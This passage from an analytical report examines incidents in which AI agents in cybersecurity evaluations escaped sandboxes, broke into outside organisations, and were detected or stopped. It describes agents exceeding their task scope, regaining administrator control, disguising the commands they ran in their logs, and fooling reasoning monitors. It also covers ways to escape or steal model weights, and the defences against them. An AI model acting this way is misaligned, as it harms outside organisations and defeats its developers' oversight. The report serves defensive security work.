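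The events of early July also show the difference between patching a service and removing it. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about, and three early attempts to get out through the rebuilt service failed. But the service had other flaws, and agents found one within about a day of the restart, so patching had only made escape harder. After 20 July, OpenAI first blocked all outgoing traffic from the sandboxes and later removed the package service from that environment completely, which closed the route.

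The structural case has some gaps. On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandboxes, so one barrier failed. OpenAI's new design also lets high-risk work use an internal service that supplies stored web content when a task needs it. Other research can use the same service to fetch live pages if OpenAI approves the case. A flaw in that service could reopen a similar way out.

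Wiping the message board did not remove what the agents had learned, either. The model that drove the attack had been in training while agents had access to the board and the internet, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing the systems around them. A company in this position has to worry that it has been training the next intruder, which is not usually a concern after expelling a human one. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage and used it to make themselves administrators again.

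A developer can also remove an agent's reason to look for a way out. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Dropping all of them would remove the tasks on which a stronger model would show its new abilities. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends the narrower step of confirming before a test that each task has a solution in principle.

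### Alarms and the people who answered them

OpenAI's monitoring raised alarms, but Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs. The alert of 27 June came one day after agents took over the package service and two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. In Schwartau's terms, the detection time (D) was about a day, which was easily fast enough, but the response time (R) was unlimited because nobody stopped the run.

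The alert was probably easier to dismiss because the agent was being tested on hacking, which normally involves scanning networks. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response on 5 July did not know about it or why it mattered.

When OpenAI did act on an alarm, the agents moved faster than its responders. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43 agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. At 15:59 they gained full control of the machine hosting their container. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert.

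OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false. If OpenAI had treated the 19 July alert this way, the pause would have come at 12:33, two hours before the agents read the secrets. Responders can follow this rule with the existing detector, as long as they have permission to stop an experiment and a way to do it.

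A developer can switch off an agent only if it knows everywhere the agent is running. OpenAI's teams reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving this family of models, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version that was still in occasional use. OpenAI is now building tools that can stop evaluations across the company by agent, task or type of work.

Hugging Face is the better example of successful detection. OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face's security team and AI agents with detecting and stopping the activity, and Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open models when OpenAI contacted it. This is evidence that a company can catch a large group of AI agents without knowing where they come from.

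It is weaker evidence that detection can prevent harm. The agents had access for about two days and gained administrator-level control before the end of the second. Hugging Face may also have been lucky. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish, and the attack slowed considerably. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July.

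### A test network that was online by mistake

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs from its own records for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents the review found in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment, which Irregular had built, was online because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic.

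In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

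The models used a path that defenders wrongly believed was closed. They did not have to break out of anything, so the incidents are weak evidence about the strength of sandboxes. Trying a connection from each machine the model could use would have exposed the mistake before the first run. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, compares both companies' incidents and concludes that the test environment is part of the security boundary. He recommends listing every tool, credential and exit, and testing the exits before the run begins.

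Detection also failed at Anthropic, and for longer than at OpenAI. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. It found the three incidents on 24 July, though the earliest dated from April. By the end of the month it had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything. In August it discovered a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

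Such incidents are rare enough for people to check the alarms. The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A monitor that caught all six and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would have raised about 141 false alarms. If each took an hour to check, four people could check them all in a week. This is much more manageable than the 10,000 false alarms a day at the company in the earlier example, because each alarm covers a whole run instead of one event.

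### Reading what the agent writes

OpenAI already had AI monitors that might have caught its agents in time. Before July, it used them to read the reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations in this incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its current monitors would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

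This is plausible because the agents were open in their reasoning about what they were doing. One agent that refused to take part described the board's activity as "clearly infrastructure hacking". Others noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and carried on anyway. A fairly simple monitor could have flagged this, and a day's warning is more than enough for a team that has to decide within 30 minutes.

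But the estimate overstates how well the monitors would have worked. OpenAI tested them on the same incident it had studied to improve their ability to recognise this type of behaviour. The estimate doesn't include how many harmless runs the monitors would flag. It also assumes that a page would have led to action, although the alert on 27 June did not. METR's investigation could not settle these questions because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

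Anthropic tried several new safeguards on its own incidents. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Monitors that read the reasoning afterwards caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 one. The model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake in July, when they reported that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September they wrote that they should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' statements. When they reran Mythos 5 with clearer signs that the systems were real, it still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

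In one experiment, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of single actions from the incident, without the preceding reasoning. These copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. This suggests that a developer could address the problem with two monitors, one that reads the agent's reasoning and one that sees only its actions and their results. The agent might still persuade the first monitor, but the second would not see its reasoning.

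The second monitor needs records that the agent cannot alter. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had developed a way to make the record show one command while they ran another. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained such substitutions, though all the ones it noticed were small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that reach its graders and monitors. These accounts are hard to reconcile. Until someone reconciles them, the safe course is to compare an agent's record with one from network equipment outside the sandbox, which the agent should have no way to change.

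METR saw no sign that the agents were inclined to disguise their reasoning, and suspects that this is because OpenAI tries not to train on it. OpenAI takes this precaution because a model penalised for what it writes may learn to write something more acceptable and behave just as badly. Developers can still train on reasoning accidentally, as Anthropic found in spring 2026, when it discovered that configuration errors had caused a fraction of its training runs to use the models' reasoning. The ability to read an agent's reasoning is one of the best advantages a developer has over an ordinary defender, and training on that reasoning could destroy this advantage without anyone noticing.

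### Telling the agent where to stop

After the incident, OpenAI also ran preliminary experiments in which it gave a model the instructions and surrounding software that customers of its coding product get, which encourage the model to stay within bounds. The model's tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym fell to less than 1% of the baseline.

This figure also benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI designed the experiment around behaviour it had already seen. OpenAI says only that the tendency "can drop" this far, which may describe the best result rather than the usual one. It also told METR, which was investigating, that its own researchers could not query the model that had driven most of the attack. The experiments may therefore have used other models, which could be easier to restrain.

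Even a hundredfold reduction would leave a lot of risk in a large test. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 agents, and 5% of them, or 1,000, would attack something outside their task. If better instructions cut the share to 0.05%, ten would remain. Ten agents would probably get less far than 1,000, and they might never find each other. But in July, a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others.

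Clear instructions are still worth giving because they take almost no effort. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state which systems are in scope and to write limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet". It had told the models in earlier prompts that they had no internet access, which was false and gave them an excuse to treat real systems as simulated.

### Keeping a model's weights inside

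A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own hardware, where the developer can't monitor it or shut it down. An outsider could steal the weights, and so could the model itself, acting as an agent.

The best-known standard for protecting weights comes from RAND, an American research institute. In 2024 it defined five security levels by the attackers that each should be able to stop:

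| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers |
| 5 | Those hackers' highest-priority operations |

A misaligned agent does not fit neatly on this scale. It starts from an insider's position, and the strongest models now have skills that used to require a well-funded team. A developer that meets level 3 against human insiders may not meet it against thousands of agents working together.

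RAND's advice includes keeping fewer copies of the weights and letting fewer people access them. After the incident, OpenAI moved the affected models' weights to restricted storage, deleted the copies in their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys. Anthropic has cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold weights, and its computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default.

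Developers can also exploit the size of the weights by limiting how fast data can leave. The time to copy a file out is

time = size in bits ÷ outgoing bits per second

A cluster might hold a model with one terabyte of weights (8 × 10¹² bits) and have to send text to 1,000 users. If each user receives 50 tokens (short pieces of words) a second, at about four bytes per token, the cluster sends 200,000 bytes, or 1.6 megabits, per second. A limit of 2 megabits per second would leave this text unaffected. The table compares that limit with two faster connections. Its middle column covers a private file that OpenAI's agents took during the incident.

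| Outgoing limit | 10 kB of passwords | 731 MB test file | 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | Instant | 0.6 seconds | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | Instant | 58 seconds | 22 hours |
| 2 megabits per second | 0.04 seconds | 49 minutes | 46 days |

Under the strictest limit, a thief who used the whole connection would need 46 days and would block every user's text in the meantime. One who used only the spare 0.4 megabits would need about 230 days. Anyone can calculate Schwartau's P in this case, which is unusual, and even a slow security team should notice a leak that lasts for months.

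The thief can shorten the time by compressing the weights. Storing each number with a quarter of the bits would cut 46 days to 12, and the model would often still work well. The limit must also apply to all routes combined, since ten routes with 2 megabits each would cut the time to a tenth.

An agent with enough control could also open a new route. On 19 July OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to create public connection points in the company's cloud network, which potentially exposed some internal systems to the internet. Equipment that enforces the limit should therefore reject all changes from accounts inside the cluster.

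As with covert channels, a bandwidth limit protects only large files. Most of the damage in July came from credentials and test data, which would have been small enough to get through. The limit also doesn't stop an agent from secretly running extra copies of itself on the developer's own machines. It keeps the weights from leaving and should be one of the cheaper barriers to maintain, but developers still need other defenses for smaller data.

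### What isolation costs

In its first disclosure, OpenAI acknowledged that its new restrictions came "at the cost of research velocity". The company also paused reinforcement learning training on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold as of 26 August. OpenAI refers to "significant cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a figure. Some of that cost and delay came from checking the models' behaviour, so the share due to isolation alone is unknown.

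Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, paused training in its riskier environments. Its larger effort had started in April, before anybody knew about the incidents. According to Anthropic, about 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped work on most new features. This effort largely overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, where the incidents happened.

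Much of this was the cost of adding isolation late. The continuing cost depends on how much access the agents' work requires.

| Access | What the agent can do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Packages copied into the sandbox beforehand, no network | Write and run code with software chosen in advance | The agent breaks the sandbox itself |
| A package store without internet access | Install anything in the store | Agents use the store to communicate or to attack other internal systems |
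| A service that fetches packages on request | Install almost any public software | The service becomes a way out, as at OpenAI |
| Open internet access | Research, browse and use online services | The agent attacks real systems directly |

Giving each sandbox its own copy of the packages would have been enough for many of the tasks in a test like ExploitGym, although someone has to work out in advance which packages each task needs. Leaving one out makes the task impossible, and impossible tasks are what led agents to look for ways out in the first place. Separate copies also remove the shared space where agents could leave notes. The storage costs little compared with running the models.

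Some work cannot be done in isolation. A research assistant needs to read the web, and a tester may need internet access to find out how a model behaves on real networks. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in one of its tests, and in August it reported that the model had taken unauthorised actions online. In such cases the developer has to rely on limiting what the agent may do and stopping it quickly.

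Isolating tasks that don't need internet access makes it easier to stop misuse in the rest. Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 agent tasks a day, and its monitor wrongly flags 1% of those with internet access for possible misuse of it. If all of them have access, staff must check 100 false alarms a day. Running 8,000 of the tasks without any network would cut that to 20, giving staff five times as long for each. Any sign of outside traffic from an isolated sandbox would be unambiguous, so software could shut the task down without human approval.
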